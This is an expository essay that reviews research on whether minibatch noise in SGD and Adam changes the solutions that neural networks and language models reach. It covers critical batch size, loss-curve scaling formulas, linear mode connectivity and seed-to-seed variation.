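*High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) studies SGD in which each step uses one new example, as the dimension d grows. It tracks a few summary quantities, such as how well the weights match the right answer. Under certain conditions, these quantities follow a differential equation when d is large. If the step size is small enough relative to d, this is the equation for gradient flow on the population loss. At a critical step size, proportional to 1/d in the paper's examples, the equation has an extra term due to noise.

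The reason is that noise acts in all d directions at once. Over one unit of training time, the squared lengths of the random displacements have a sum roughly proportional to ηd. This sum vanishes as d grows if η is much smaller than 1/d, but not if η = c/d for some constant c.

#### Finding a pattern in noisy matrices

In one of their examples, every data point is a d-by-d matrix λvvᵀ + W, where v is a hidden direction of length 1, λ is the strength of the signal, and W is fresh random noise with variance 1 in each entry. The model has a weight vector x, and its loss is the squared distance between xxᵀ and the data point. Let m be the component of x along v, and r² the squared length of the rest. With η = c/d, they follow

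dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²) and dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c)

Gradient flow is the case c = 0, where r² falls to zero and m² rises to λ, so x ends up pointing exactly along v. With noise, r² settles at c instead, and this scatter leaves less length for the signal. m² ends at λ − c if λ is greater than c, but if λ is less than c, m ends at zero and the model has learned nothing about v.

Ben Arous and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 dimensions and c = 1. SGD found the direction at λ = 1.2 but not at λ = 0.8. They consider only batches of one, but since the additional term is proportional to the noise variance, larger batches should replace c with c/B. For c = 1, this gives the following values for the cosine of the angle between x and v, which is 1 for a perfect match:

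| Batch size | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Exact gradient | 1 | 1 |

The step size is the same in every row, so the differences come from batch noise alone. At λ = 0.8, whether the model learns anything depends on whether the batch size is one or two.

But this fork disappears when the noise is removed. Suppose a noisy run at λ = 0.8 has failed to find v and then switches to exact gradients. The scatter r² shrinks, and the small chance overlap with v starts to grow exponentially. The run finds v in a time that grows only as log d, much as a noiseless run does from a random start. It might end at −v instead, but xxᵀ is the same for both. In the switching test, this run would look like a golden path with a long delay.

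#### A fork with three-dimensional arrays

The same paper considers data points that are d-by-d-by-d arrays. Their signal is the product of three copies of v, so the growth of m now depends on m² instead of m. At c = 1 and r² = 1, the equation becomes

dm/dt = 6m(λm − (1 + m²)²)

At λ = 4, m grows toward 1 if it starts above about 0.30 and shrinks toward zero if it starts below. With exact gradients, a run that starts at m = 0.2 still reaches the signal, because r² soon shrinks and removes the barrier. A noisy run from the same start loses its initial information about the signal.

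Reducing the noise afterwards helps little, because the overlap is now tiny and grows at a rate proportional to its square. According to the noiseless equation, the recovery time grows roughly as d^(2/3). For large d this is in effect a harmful fork, and it occurs with fresh data. But it requires starting weights that already overlap substantially with the answer, which random weights in high dimensions don't.

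#### Forks that noise does not cause

Ben Arous and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network to separate two overlapping groups of points. They prove that, from random starting weights, SGD first approaches a poor classifier with probability one half. The starting weights, not the noise, determine the outcome, because the proof applies in the limit where the groups no longer overlap and the additional noise term vanishes.

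Noiseless runs can reach different minima from one another, at least in a very small network, and the function-distance test of Vyas and colleagues can fail in that case. In a related problem, the probability of a poor outcome falls to zero as the network gets wider.

### Networks that can read single examples

Noise can also have the opposite effect on whether learning succeeds. In a parity problem, the input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. The subset is easy to find from individual examples because each one gives a linear equation about it, and somewhat more examples than there are bits are usually enough to solve for it.

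Averages over the whole data distribution are much less useful, because the labels for different subsets are uncorrelated, so a wrong guess about the subset gives an average of zero, however close it was. A learner that can only ask for such averages, and gets each answer with a small error, is called a statistical query learner. Michael Kearns proved that no efficient learner of this kind can learn parities.

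An exact population gradient, rounded to limited precision, is a set of such averages. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when SGD can do more. Suppose that every component of the gradient lies between −1 and 1 and that the computer rounds it to multiples of ρ:

- If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any method that learns from examples, including the one for parities.
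- If the batch size is well above 1/ρ², by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of weights and steps, SGD can do no more than statistical queries.

With a precision of 0.001, the first case covers batch sizes below 125, and the second covers batch sizes of several million or more. The behavior at batch sizes in between is unknown.

#### How a gradient reveals an example

The proof constructs a network in which one gradient component equals the share of the B examples in a batch that have some property. An SGD step stores this number in a weight. One example changes the share by 1/B, so if the rounding is finer than that, the network can recover the exact count.

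In fresh batches, the network then counts the examples that begin with a certain sequence of bits, and extends the sequence until only one example in a batch matches. Each further count is zero or one, and reveals a bit of that example. After collecting enough examples this way, it runs the learning method built into its starting weights.

This is a provable case of a helpful fork when training uses fresh data, because small batches can solve problems that very large ones cannot. Small batches help because their gradients contain information about single examples, not because the weights move randomly. Abbe and colleagues show that gradient descent on a fixed set of N examples can do what small batches do, without any randomness, if its precision is finer than 1/(8N).

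#### Why this does not decide natural cases

The constructed network needs starting weights that encode a complete learning method, and an activation function with flat parts that keep those weights from changing. Abbe and colleagues write that this network "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". An ordinary network with random starting weights has no mechanism for extracting examples from its gradients and no built-in method for using them.

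The theorem shows that nobody can prove the golden path hypothesis for all networks. A proof would need assumptions about the network and its starting weights as well as the data. Abbe and colleagues mention that even requiring the network's output to start near zero can greatly change what gradient methods are able to learn.

### One problem with fresh and with reused data

Phase retrieval means recovering a hidden direction from squared measurements, a problem that occurs in X-ray crystallography. Each label is the square of the input's component along the hidden direction, plus noise of variance σ². Squaring removes the component's sign, which makes the loss non-convex.

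#### Fresh data

In *Escaping mediocrity* (2023), Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues analyzed online SGD with a batch size of one on this problem. In the simplest version, the model has a single neuron whose weights keep a fixed length. The overlap between its direction and the hidden one, m, ranges from −1 to 1. The population loss exceeds its minimum by 2(1 − m²), so it is highest at m = 0. In d dimensions, a random start has an overlap of about 1/√d. Training therefore starts near the maximum loss, where the loss surface is flat in nearly every direction and one might expect noise to help.

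For large d, the overlap follows

dm/dt = m[4(1 − 6γ)(1 − m²) − 2γσ²]

where γ is the step size, scaled so that the formula does not contain d. As γ goes to zero, this becomes gradient flow. Both terms that contain γ come from noise, and both slow the growth of m. The time until the excess loss has fallen by a fraction T is approximately

ln(Td + 1 − T) / (8(1 − 6γ) − 4γσ²)

The step size that needs the fewest examples is 1/(12 + σ²). The denominator in the training time is then 4, compared with 8 for gradient flow, so noise doubles the training time. With 3,000 dimensions and no label noise, SGD needs about 51,000 examples to reduce the excess loss by a tenth. At twice the best step size or more, SGD never leaves the flat region.

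This equation includes only the average effect of noise. Arnaboldi and colleagues added the random fluctuations and compared the result with simulated SGD in 3,000 dimensions. The fluctuations hardly changed the escape time. They matter if a run starts at exactly m = 0, which gradient flow can never leave, but random initialization almost never puts it there. Wider networks escape sooner, but only by a constant factor.

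After escaping, SGD moves toward the same solution as gradient flow, up to its sign. Label noise leaves an excess loss of γσ²/(1 − 6γ), which goes to zero as the step size does. When the step size is below the limit, this is a golden path, and noise only slows training and adds scatter.

#### Reused data

*Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes* (Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová, 2021) compares gradient descent with several noisy methods on phase retrieval, using a limited set of examples and repeated passes. The noisy methods include ordinary SGD and a "persistent" version in which examples stay in the batch for some time. In some settings, noisy methods recovered the hidden direction perfectly and gradient descent did not.

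They also used a method from statistical physics to calculate the full course of training for very large systems whose initial weights already contained some information about the answer. Gradient descent could generalize better when the initial weights contained less of this information.

The shape of the loss probably explains why noise helps here but not with fresh data. For the single neuron that Arnaboldi and colleagues analyzed, the population loss has no poor local minima, only minima at the hidden direction and its opposite, so a run that has left the flat region doesn't need noise to avoid getting stuck. With limited examples, the training loss is much rougher, and gradient descent can get stuck where a noisy run keeps moving. The two papers use different starting points and amounts of data, so they are not a controlled comparison of fresh and reused examples.

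## Do language models follow one path whatever the batch size?

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, usually shows the model each text only once. This makes it mostly online, so the golden path hypothesis should apply to it if it applies to anything in practice. However, most experiments at this scale were designed to find out how large a batch can be before it wastes text, not to test the hypothesis. They usually change the step size along with the batch size, which makes them harder to interpret.

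### Critical batch size

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient and so allows a larger step, but the returns diminish. Let G be the exact gradient, H the Hessian and Σ the covariance of the gradient from one example. To second order, a step of size η on a batch of B examples lowers the expected loss by

η‖G‖² − ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(ΣH)/B)

With the best step size, this reduction is proportional to

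B / (B + B_noise), where B_noise = tr(ΣH) / GᵀHG

The critical batch size is the size beyond which a larger batch no longer saves a proportional number of steps, and B_noise is an estimate of it. When B is far below B_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step, so a run needs about half as many steps and about the same number of examples. Doubling a batch that is already far above B_noise hardly reduces the number of steps, so the run needs nearly twice as many examples. At B = B_noise, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

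Computing H for a large model takes too long, so researchers often leave it out and use the simple noise scale tr(Σ)/‖G‖², which Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. It equals B_noise if the curvature is the same in every direction, and the derivation assumes plain SGD, but neither condition holds for language models.

### Branched training

William Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size more directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took checkpoints (saved states) of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, language models with about 1 and 7 billion weights, and trained several copies of each checkpoint with different batch sizes. When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the step size by √k, following the square-root rule for Adam.

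They compared the copies' smoothed training losses after 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss was at most 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. The method assumes that a copy that has caught up by then will not fall behind later.

The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The two models had similar curves. The simple noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model it did not follow the same trend.

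Merrill and colleagues then trained three 1B models on 608 billion tokens each, followed by 50 billion tokens during which the step size fell to zero:

| Batch size in sequences | Steps saved | Loss before the final decay | Loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and 4,096 after 503 billion | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
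| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

#### Why rejoining the loss is weak evidence here

Merrill and colleagues' branched runs resemble the switching test that Vyas and colleagues ran on GPT-2-small, but Vyas and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so a larger batch meant less noise. Merrill and colleagues raised the step size with the batch size by the square-root rule, which is meant to keep the overall noise about the same. Two runs with the same noise would tend to take the same path at a fork, so below the critical batch size we should expect their losses to match under either hypothesis.

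The three long runs are more informative because a batch of 4,096 was far above the critical size at the start, and the scaling rule no longer works above that size. The run with growing batches had a noisy start and still ended with the lowest loss. If there were a harmful fork, a noisy start would have done lasting damage.

If the noise from small batches led training to a much better minimum, the run with batches of 4,096 sequences throughout should have ended clearly worse than the run with growing batches. It ended only 0.007 worse, and it took fewer than half as many steps, which could explain the whole difference.

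The final decay also had the effect that the golden path hypothesis predicts. It lowered the loss of the small-batch run by 0.057 and the losses of the other two by about 0.046, which cut the spread among the three from 0.017 to 0.007. This suggests much of the spread was scatter. But with one run per schedule, the comparison could not reveal a small fork, and the small-batch run did best on a set of question-answering tasks, ahead of the run with growing batches.

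### Which directions suffer from a larger batch?

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, used branching to find where in the weights a larger batch hurts training. In the base run, they trained a small language model with Muon on 1.7 billion tokens, in batches of 128,000 tokens. Every 1,000 steps, they copied the model and trained each copy for another 134 million tokens.

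Some copies switched to batches 16 times as large, with steps four times as large, for the 85 million weights in the hidden layers. These copies ended with a higher loss than copies that kept the small batches. In other copies, Dang and colleagues applied small-batch updates in a few chosen directions and large-batch updates in all the rest:

- Keeping small batches in the 768 sharpest directions, about 0.001% of the total, removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss in branches started between steps 1,000 and 9,000.
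- Keeping them in only the 16 sharpest directions removed up to 27%.
- Keeping them in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%.

"Sharpest" here means having the highest curvature after allowing for how Muon rescales gradients.

The sign-based optimizer described earlier, which Muon reduces to for a single weight, shows how this can happen. When the batch is 16 times as large, the square-root rule makes the step size four times as large. In a direction where noise dominates, the larger batch also makes the average progress per step four times as large at the same step size, so one large-batch step replaces 16 small-batch steps. In a sharp direction with little noise, the sign was already almost always right, so the larger batch adds almost nothing and one large-batch step replaces only four small-batch steps. The square-root rule therefore suits the noisy directions but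 makes training too slow in the sharp ones.

This fits a golden path, because errors in sharp directions usually fade quickly once the settings are right. But Dang and colleagues did not switch the copies back to small batches to see whether their losses would rejoin. Protecting the 768 sharpest directions also left at least 40% of the extra loss, and protecting sharp directions made no significant difference in branches started at steps 11,000 and 12,000, when the step size was decaying.

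### Why might growing batches help?

Fazla and colleagues, whose growing batches beat both small and large fixed ones, explain the benefit by a change in the noise. They moved the weights of untrained language models a distance r from their starting point, in random directions, and measured the variance of the batch gradient there. It grew roughly as

g² + c²rᵃ

where g and c are constants. The exponent a was 0.98 for a model with 100 million weights and 1.49 for one with 1 billion. Since training moves the weights away from their starting point, small batches would be accurate enough early on, and larger ones would become necessary later. Their schedule raises the batch size in powers of two to keep the estimated variance at or below its initial level.

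Random directions may not be typical of the path that training takes, so this evidence supports the schedule only indirectly. The accompanying theorems concern how many examples it takes to find a point with a small gradient, not which point training finds.

Fazla and colleagues interpret their results using the distinction between online training, which uses fresh data, and offline training, which reuses it. When a model trains on fresh text, progress on the training loss is also progress on new text. This did not always hold for reused images when they trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, for 200 passes over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Runs with growing batches reached a lower training loss than runs with small ones, but the small-batch runs had the lowest test loss.

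On ImageNet, the test loss after 90 passes was 0.914 with large batches and about 0.926 with small or growing ones. The classifier was still far from fitting the training data perfectly, which was not the case on the two CIFAR sets. How closely a network fits its training data may therefore matter more than the number of passes. These image experiments do not isolate batch noise, because Fazla and colleagues scaled the step size with the batch size, keeping η/B constant.

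### Predicting the loss from progress and noise

Developers usually lower the step size during pretraining, and the loss then drops faster. Several formulas predict this drop by splitting the loss into one part that depends on total progress and another that depends on noise.

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed the formula

L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

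S₁ is the sum of all step sizes so far, which is the training time used earlier. S₂ measures how much the step size has recently fallen. Cutting the step size by Δ adds Δ to S₂ at first, then 0.999Δ at the next step, 0.999²Δ at the one after, and so on, up to a total of 1,000Δ. An increase in step size subtracts from S₂ in the same way.

They fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps with a 594-million-weight model and obtained

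L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.55) − 0.411·S₂

After 20,000 steps at a constant step size of 0.0002, S₁ is 4 and the predicted loss is about 2.83. If the step size then falls to 0.00002, S₂ eventually reaches 0.18, which lowers the predicted loss by 0.074. About two thirds of this drop occurs in the first 1,000 steps after the change.

The formula then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules it had not been fitted to, with an average error of about 0.2%, or about 0.006 in loss. One of these schedules raised and lowered the step size several times, although the step size never rose after warmup in either of the fitted runs.

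#### A slower drop than in a single bowl

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, started from the same idea. If training stayed close to gradient flow, two runs with the same sum of step sizes would have the same loss. They found that the losses were indeed similar, but that a run with a decaying step size ended lower. They describe this extra reduction as

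D Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · [1 − (1 + Cηₖ^(−γ)Sₖ)^(−β)]

Here ηₖ is the step size at step k, Sₖ is the sum of step sizes from step k onward, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Each cut in step size lowers the loss in proportion to the cut, but the full effect takes time.

The bowl explains the proportionality, because for small steps its excess loss from scatter is proportional to η. If the bowl had only one curvature, this excess would decay exponentially after η was cut. Luo and colleagues found that a power law fits language models better, and proved that a bowl with many suitably distributed curvatures produces nearly the same formula.

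The proof does not produce the factor ηₖ^(−γ), which seems necessary to fit the data. Luo and colleagues suspect that lowering the step size, besides removing scatter, changes the local shape of the loss, as it does at the edge of stability.

They tested the full formula on models with 25, 100 and 400 million weights. They fitted it to three runs for each size, then predicted the loss in runs with other schedules, some three times as long. The mean absolute error was between 0.004 and 0.005. They also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. This schedule kept the step size high for a long time before reducing it, and it beat the widely used cosine schedule in a real run.

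*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) later added a term like S₂ to a scaling law for models trained on both images and text.

#### Curves that coincide across model sizes

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu, Xiao and colleagues compared transformers of different sizes, from 10 to 80 million weights, trained to predict the next token in chess games and in CIFAR-5m images. They trained each model for about as long as makes the best use of computation at its size.

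They subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each curve and divided the remainder by its final value. The curves for all sizes then nearly coincided. When the step size decayed to zero, the divided curves differed less between sizes than the undivided curves differed between random seeds. A simple model of SGD noise also predicted the loss curves under different schedules.

This supports the split into progress and noise, but it is weaker evidence about forks than it may seem. If two seeds led to solutions with different final losses, dividing each curve by its own final loss would hide much of that difference.

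#### What the accuracy of these formulas implies

Suppose a run cuts its step size for a while and then restores it. In the formula of Tissue and colleagues, S₂ rises and then returns to zero, so the run ends with the same loss as a constant-step-size run with the same S₁. Under this formula, the temporary cut slows progress but has no other lasting effect.

A fork would break this rule if its two branches led to different losses. Runs on one branch would need their own values of L₀ or A, and constants fitted to other runs would predict their losses poorly. The accuracy of the formulas suggests any such effect was at most around 0.01 in these experiments.

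But the formulas would miss some forks. Tissue and colleagues fit theirs for a given peak step size, warmup and batch size, and Luo and colleagues also hold these fixed. The runs used to fit each set of constants were therefore about equally noisy early on, and if early noise determines which solution a run reaches, they may all have taken the same branch. Because the formulas account for changes in step size but not batch size, they are also more directly relevant to the preprint's version of the golden path hypothesis than to the conference version. Direct evidence for language models with different batch sizes comes from switching experiments, such as those in which Wang and colleagues saw the loss catch up.

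More importantly, fitting a formula to the loss cannot show whether two runs make the same predictions or have similar weights. In the two-weight example, the loss is the same all along the valley, so such a formula could fit both ends of the drift perfectly.

### The river valley

Tissue and colleagues picture the loss as a playground slide. Training moves down the slide while oscillating between its side walls, and a smaller step size reduces the oscillation. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) mathematically develops a similar picture, in which the loss is a deep valley with steep walls and a river that descends gently along its floor.

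With a large step size, a run moves quickly downstream but bounces high up the valley walls, so its loss is higher than it would be on the river at the same point. When the step size falls, the run settles toward the river and the loss drops. This explains why keeping the step size high for most of training can help.

The paper proves a version of this for SGD with small steps. After an initial period, and for a limited time, the run's position along the river after k steps is close to that of a noiseless run at training time ηk, apart from a possible time shift. The scatter across the valley raises the loss by about ησ²/4 per steep direction, as in the bowl, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in each direction.

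That is almost a mathematical statement of the golden path hypothesis, including its delay. But the theorem assumes that the loss has a single river. A fork would correspond to a river that splits, with noise influencing which branch a run takes, and we cannot tell from the theorem whether the loss of a real language model has such splits.

If the valley has a broad, nearly level floor instead of a narrow river, noise can also push a run sideways. Two runs could then have the same loss and be equally far along the valley, but be at different points across its floor.

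### Adam and Muon change with the batch size

Unlike SGD, Adam does not follow its noiseless path on average even in a bowl, because the typical gradient size by which it divides each step includes the noise. If a weight has exact gradient G and noise variance σ² per example, its average step is roughly

ηG / √(G² + σ²/B)

This leaves out momentum and assumes that Adam averages the squared gradients over many steps. Consider two weights with σ = 1 and gradients of 0.1 and 0.01:

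| Batch size | Average step of the first weight, divided by η | Average step of the second weight, divided by η | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Exact gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With SGD, the ratio would be 10 at every batch size. With Adam, a larger batch makes the average step longer and changes its direction. Unlike gradient descent, noiseless Adam moves almost every weight by the same amount. Small and large batches could therefore follow different paths even without scatter. The loss of GPT-2-small, trained with Adam, still rejoined the large-batch curve.

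#### SGD can match Adam with small batches

At small batch sizes, Adam's average step is proportional to each weight's gradient, so Adam should behave more like SGD. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. As expected, carefully tuned SGD with momentum came close to Adam at the smallest batch size but fell further behind as batches grew.

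They also trained a 410-million-weight model for 500,000 steps in batches of eight, and a 1-billion-weight model for 850,000 steps in batches of 16. In both cases, SGD reached lower perplexity (a measure that rises and falls with the loss) than Adam. When they instead compared runs with the same number of steps, more training also narrowed SGD's disadvantage at larger batch sizes. So SGD was slow with large batches rather than stuck in a worse solution. In their experiments, Adam made faster progress per step with larger batches, while SGD's critical batch size was close to one.

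#### What should stay the same when the batch size changes?

Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, where β₂ is one of its settings. With β₂ = 0.95, that is 20 steps, which contain about 10,000 sequences in batches of 512 but only 20 in batches of one. In 2025, Martin Marek and colleagues proposed adjusting β₂ to keep the amount of data in the average constant, which requires a value of about 0.9999 for batches of one. A comparison with fixed β₂ can therefore make small batches look worse because the average is too noisy, not because they lead to a worse solution.

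Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for adjusting a combination of Muon and AdamW to larger batches, and the best rule differed between language and images. For the language model, the rule that worked best overall kept the step sizes fixed and raised Muon's weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For images from CIFAR-5m, the best rule raised the step sizes with the square root of the batch size and left the weight decay unchanged.

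Even which optimizer was best depended on the batch size. With separate tuning at each size, the optimizer SOAP had the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but another optimizer, Shampoo, had the lowest at 2 million. With these methods, there is no obvious way to run "the same" training at another batch size, so it is hard to say what a noiseless version of a noisy run would be.

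#### Adam can favor sharper regions

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived a correction for Adam similar to the modified loss for SGD. Its main term penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, which they use as a stand-in for sharpness. Without batch noise, the coefficient is proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

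where β₁ controls how long Adam remembers past gradients. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, this is 9 − 19 = −10. A negative value means that Adam favors sharper regions. With β₂ = 0.999, it is −990.

Batch noise adds a positive term that grows with β₂ and is proportional to the simple noise scale divided by the batch size. According to the theory, raising β₂ with β₁ fixed at 0.9 leads to flatter regions if the batch is much smaller than twice the simple noise scale, and to sharper regions if the batch is much larger.

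To test this, Cattaneo and Shigida trained a language model with 280 million weights on about 25 billion tokens of fresh text, at one small and one large batch size. The effect of β₂ on sharpness reversed between the two, as predicted. The derivation leaves out several terms, so it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. The experiment shows batch size can influence sharpness in online training of language models. This doesn't contradict the golden path hypothesis, which doesn't cover the weights.

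### When text repeats

Good text is limited, so some developers train on the same text several times. Pretraining then becomes offline, and small batches could have a lasting advantage, as they did in the offline C4 runs of Vyas and colleagues. With batches of 512, their model trained on all of its text about 50 times.

Cattaneo and Shigida trained a small transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, for enough passes that it overfitted, and recorded the best validation perplexity before overfitting. Raising Adam's β₂ mostly improved this perplexity with small batches but worsened it with large ones. The best β₂ therefore depends on the batch size when text repeats, and a comparison that uses the same β₂ for all batch sizes may favor one of them.

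Pretraining that makes two or three passes over a very large text collection is much further from overfitting. If the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues on image classifiers carry over to language models, reused text should act almost like fresh text until the model starts to overfit. With only a few repetitions, batch size should therefore have nearly the same effect as in online training, where the model sees each text once. However, language models may memorize some passages long before they fit the rest.

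### Choosing a batch size

If training follows a golden path, noise has no lasting benefit, so batch size can be chosen by how much data and time are available. According to the formula for B_noise, a batch a quarter the size of B_noise needs five times the minimum number of steps but only 1.25 times the minimum number of examples. A batch four times the size of B_noise reverses these figures. Small batches therefore suit someone with little text, and large batches suit someone with many processors and little time. Because the critical batch size rises during training, it makes sense to start with small batches and increase them. Removing the scatter caused by noise can wait until near the end of training.

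If there is a helpful fork, training with large batches can make the final model worse in a way that longer training will not fix. It then makes sense to keep η/B high at least until the run has settled on a solution, even if a less noisy run has lower loss at first. Batch sizes should be compared by final performance on new data, because the one with the lower training loss can do worse there. The offline experiments support this approach for small data sets that a network can fit almost perfectly.

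If noise early in training could send a run to a worse minimum, a harmful fork, it would be better to start with large batches and switch to smaller ones later if computation is scarce. Growing the batch size during training would be the worst choice, so its success in the OLMo runs is evidence against a large harmful fork in pretraining on fresh text.

Under any of these hypotheses, changing the batch size requires retuning the step size, the weight decay and, with Adam, β₂. Otherwise a run can easily seem to have taken a worse path when it is only badly tuned.

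## Do runs with equal loss learn the same thing?

Most of the evidence on language models so far concerns the loss, which is an average and so gives little information about any particular input. The function-distance test of Vyas and colleagues compares predictions instead, but its baseline is the distance between two low-noise runs with different random seeds. If changing the seed alone produces very different networks, noise could have a considerable effect without exceeding that distance.

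A seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so two runs with different seeds get different batch noise at each step, but the noise is equally strong on average. The golden path hypothesis is about the strength of the noise, so it could hold even if every run ended somewhere different, as long as small and large batches led to the same outcomes in the same proportions.

### The straight line between two networks

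To find out how much the data order matters by itself, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied an image classifier and trained both copies with the same settings. Only the order of the images and their random alterations differed. If the copies end at weights w₁ and w₂, each network on the straight line between them has weights

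(1 − α)w₁ + αw₂

for some α between 0 and 1. The error barrier is the highest error rate on this line minus the average error rate of the two endpoints. Without a barrier, the two networks are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 points on each line, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders, and treated barriers below two percentage points as zero.

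When they made the copies before any training, only their smallest network had no barrier. For all the others, the error rate along the line rose to the level of random guessing. They then trained each network for a while before copying it, and looked for the point from which the barrier disappeared:

| Network | Data | Training before the copy | Share of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | None | 0% |
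| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes | 20% |

These figures measure error on test images. On the ImageNet training images, the barrier lasted longer, and for Inception-v3 it remained at every point tested.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 networks but gave every copy a full-length run with a fresh step-size schedule. The barriers were the same as before, so they depended on the state of the network when it was copied, not on how much training remained.

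So in these classifiers, the data order affects which region a run reaches only early in training. In the switching test on GPT-2-small, the noisy run kept its small batches for 60% of training. If language models behave like these classifiers, that was plenty of time for the noise to affect which region the run reached.

Two networks can compute the same function even when there is a barrier between them. In the two-weight network, (2, ½) and (½, 2) both return the input unchanged, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies it by about 1.56. Two linearly connected networks can also make different errors, so the absence of a barrier doesn't prove that their functions are the same.

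Divergence did coincide with lower accuracy in one case. Frankle and colleagues deleted most of a network's weights and retrained the rest from the values they had early in training. The sparsest of these networks matched the full network's accuracy only if retraining the same sparse network with different data orders led to linearly connected solutions.

### One changed weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also removed differences in data order. They trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on the same batches of CIFAR-10 images, in the same order and with the same alterations. The only difference was a small change to the weights of one copy.

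Kwok and colleagues found that, at the start of training, a change of 0.01% of the size of the starting weights, or a change to a single weight, was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. The same changes had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only a change of about 10% of the size of the starting weights led to a barrier.

Early training amplifies even tiny differences between runs, so two runs can diverge even when their batches are identical. Two quiet runs may therefore still reach different regions in the version of the function-distance test where all runs start from the same weights.

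Training was less sensitive to small changes with batches four times as large or a longer warmup (the initial phase in which the step size rises), and more sensitive with Adam or weight decay. A wide, shallow network was the most stable, but changes made at the start of training still produced a barrier, even with a longer warmup. These results show how far apart runs end up, but not whether small batches favor particular solutions.

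#### Reordering the neurons

The copies could have learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this by reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's weights as closely as possible. This did not shrink the barriers at all, although they cite earlier research in which the same kind of reordering can remove the barrier between networks that started from different random weights.

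They conclude that the copies differed in function. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar activations on images in their last block of layers, which supports this conclusion. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the matching method may miss the best order, and reordering cannot undo differences in scale between layers like those in the two-weight example.

### Abilities that only some seeds learn

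*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied seeds in language models, using ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Every run used the same settings and text collection, but had its own starting weights and mix of documents in each batch.

Most runs of a given model size ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ settled at about 0.5 after about 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models with this κ would choose the same answer about five times in eight. Models this small are often close to guessing, so many disagreements may come from near ties between answers rather than differences in what the models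 know.

Two of the ten largest models did clearly worse than the rest. Their losses had also spiked during training, so in these cases the loss curve showed signs of a problem.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found differences that the overall loss does not reveal. They trained many more runs per setting, which let them see how the results were distributed:

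- **Addition.** They trained small transformers on sums of numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into a group with high accuracy and a group with low accuracy.
- **Grammar.** The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first one. For "the dog that can bark will run", the first rule gives "will the dog that can bark run?", while the second moves "can". With six layers and a training set that mostly favored the correct rule, most of the 80 runs learned it perfectly, but some consistently used the wrong one.
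- **Multiple-choice questions.** They gave a language model with half a billion weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B, new random weights in its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the 80 runs scored close to zero because they did not give answers in the required format. The others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more.

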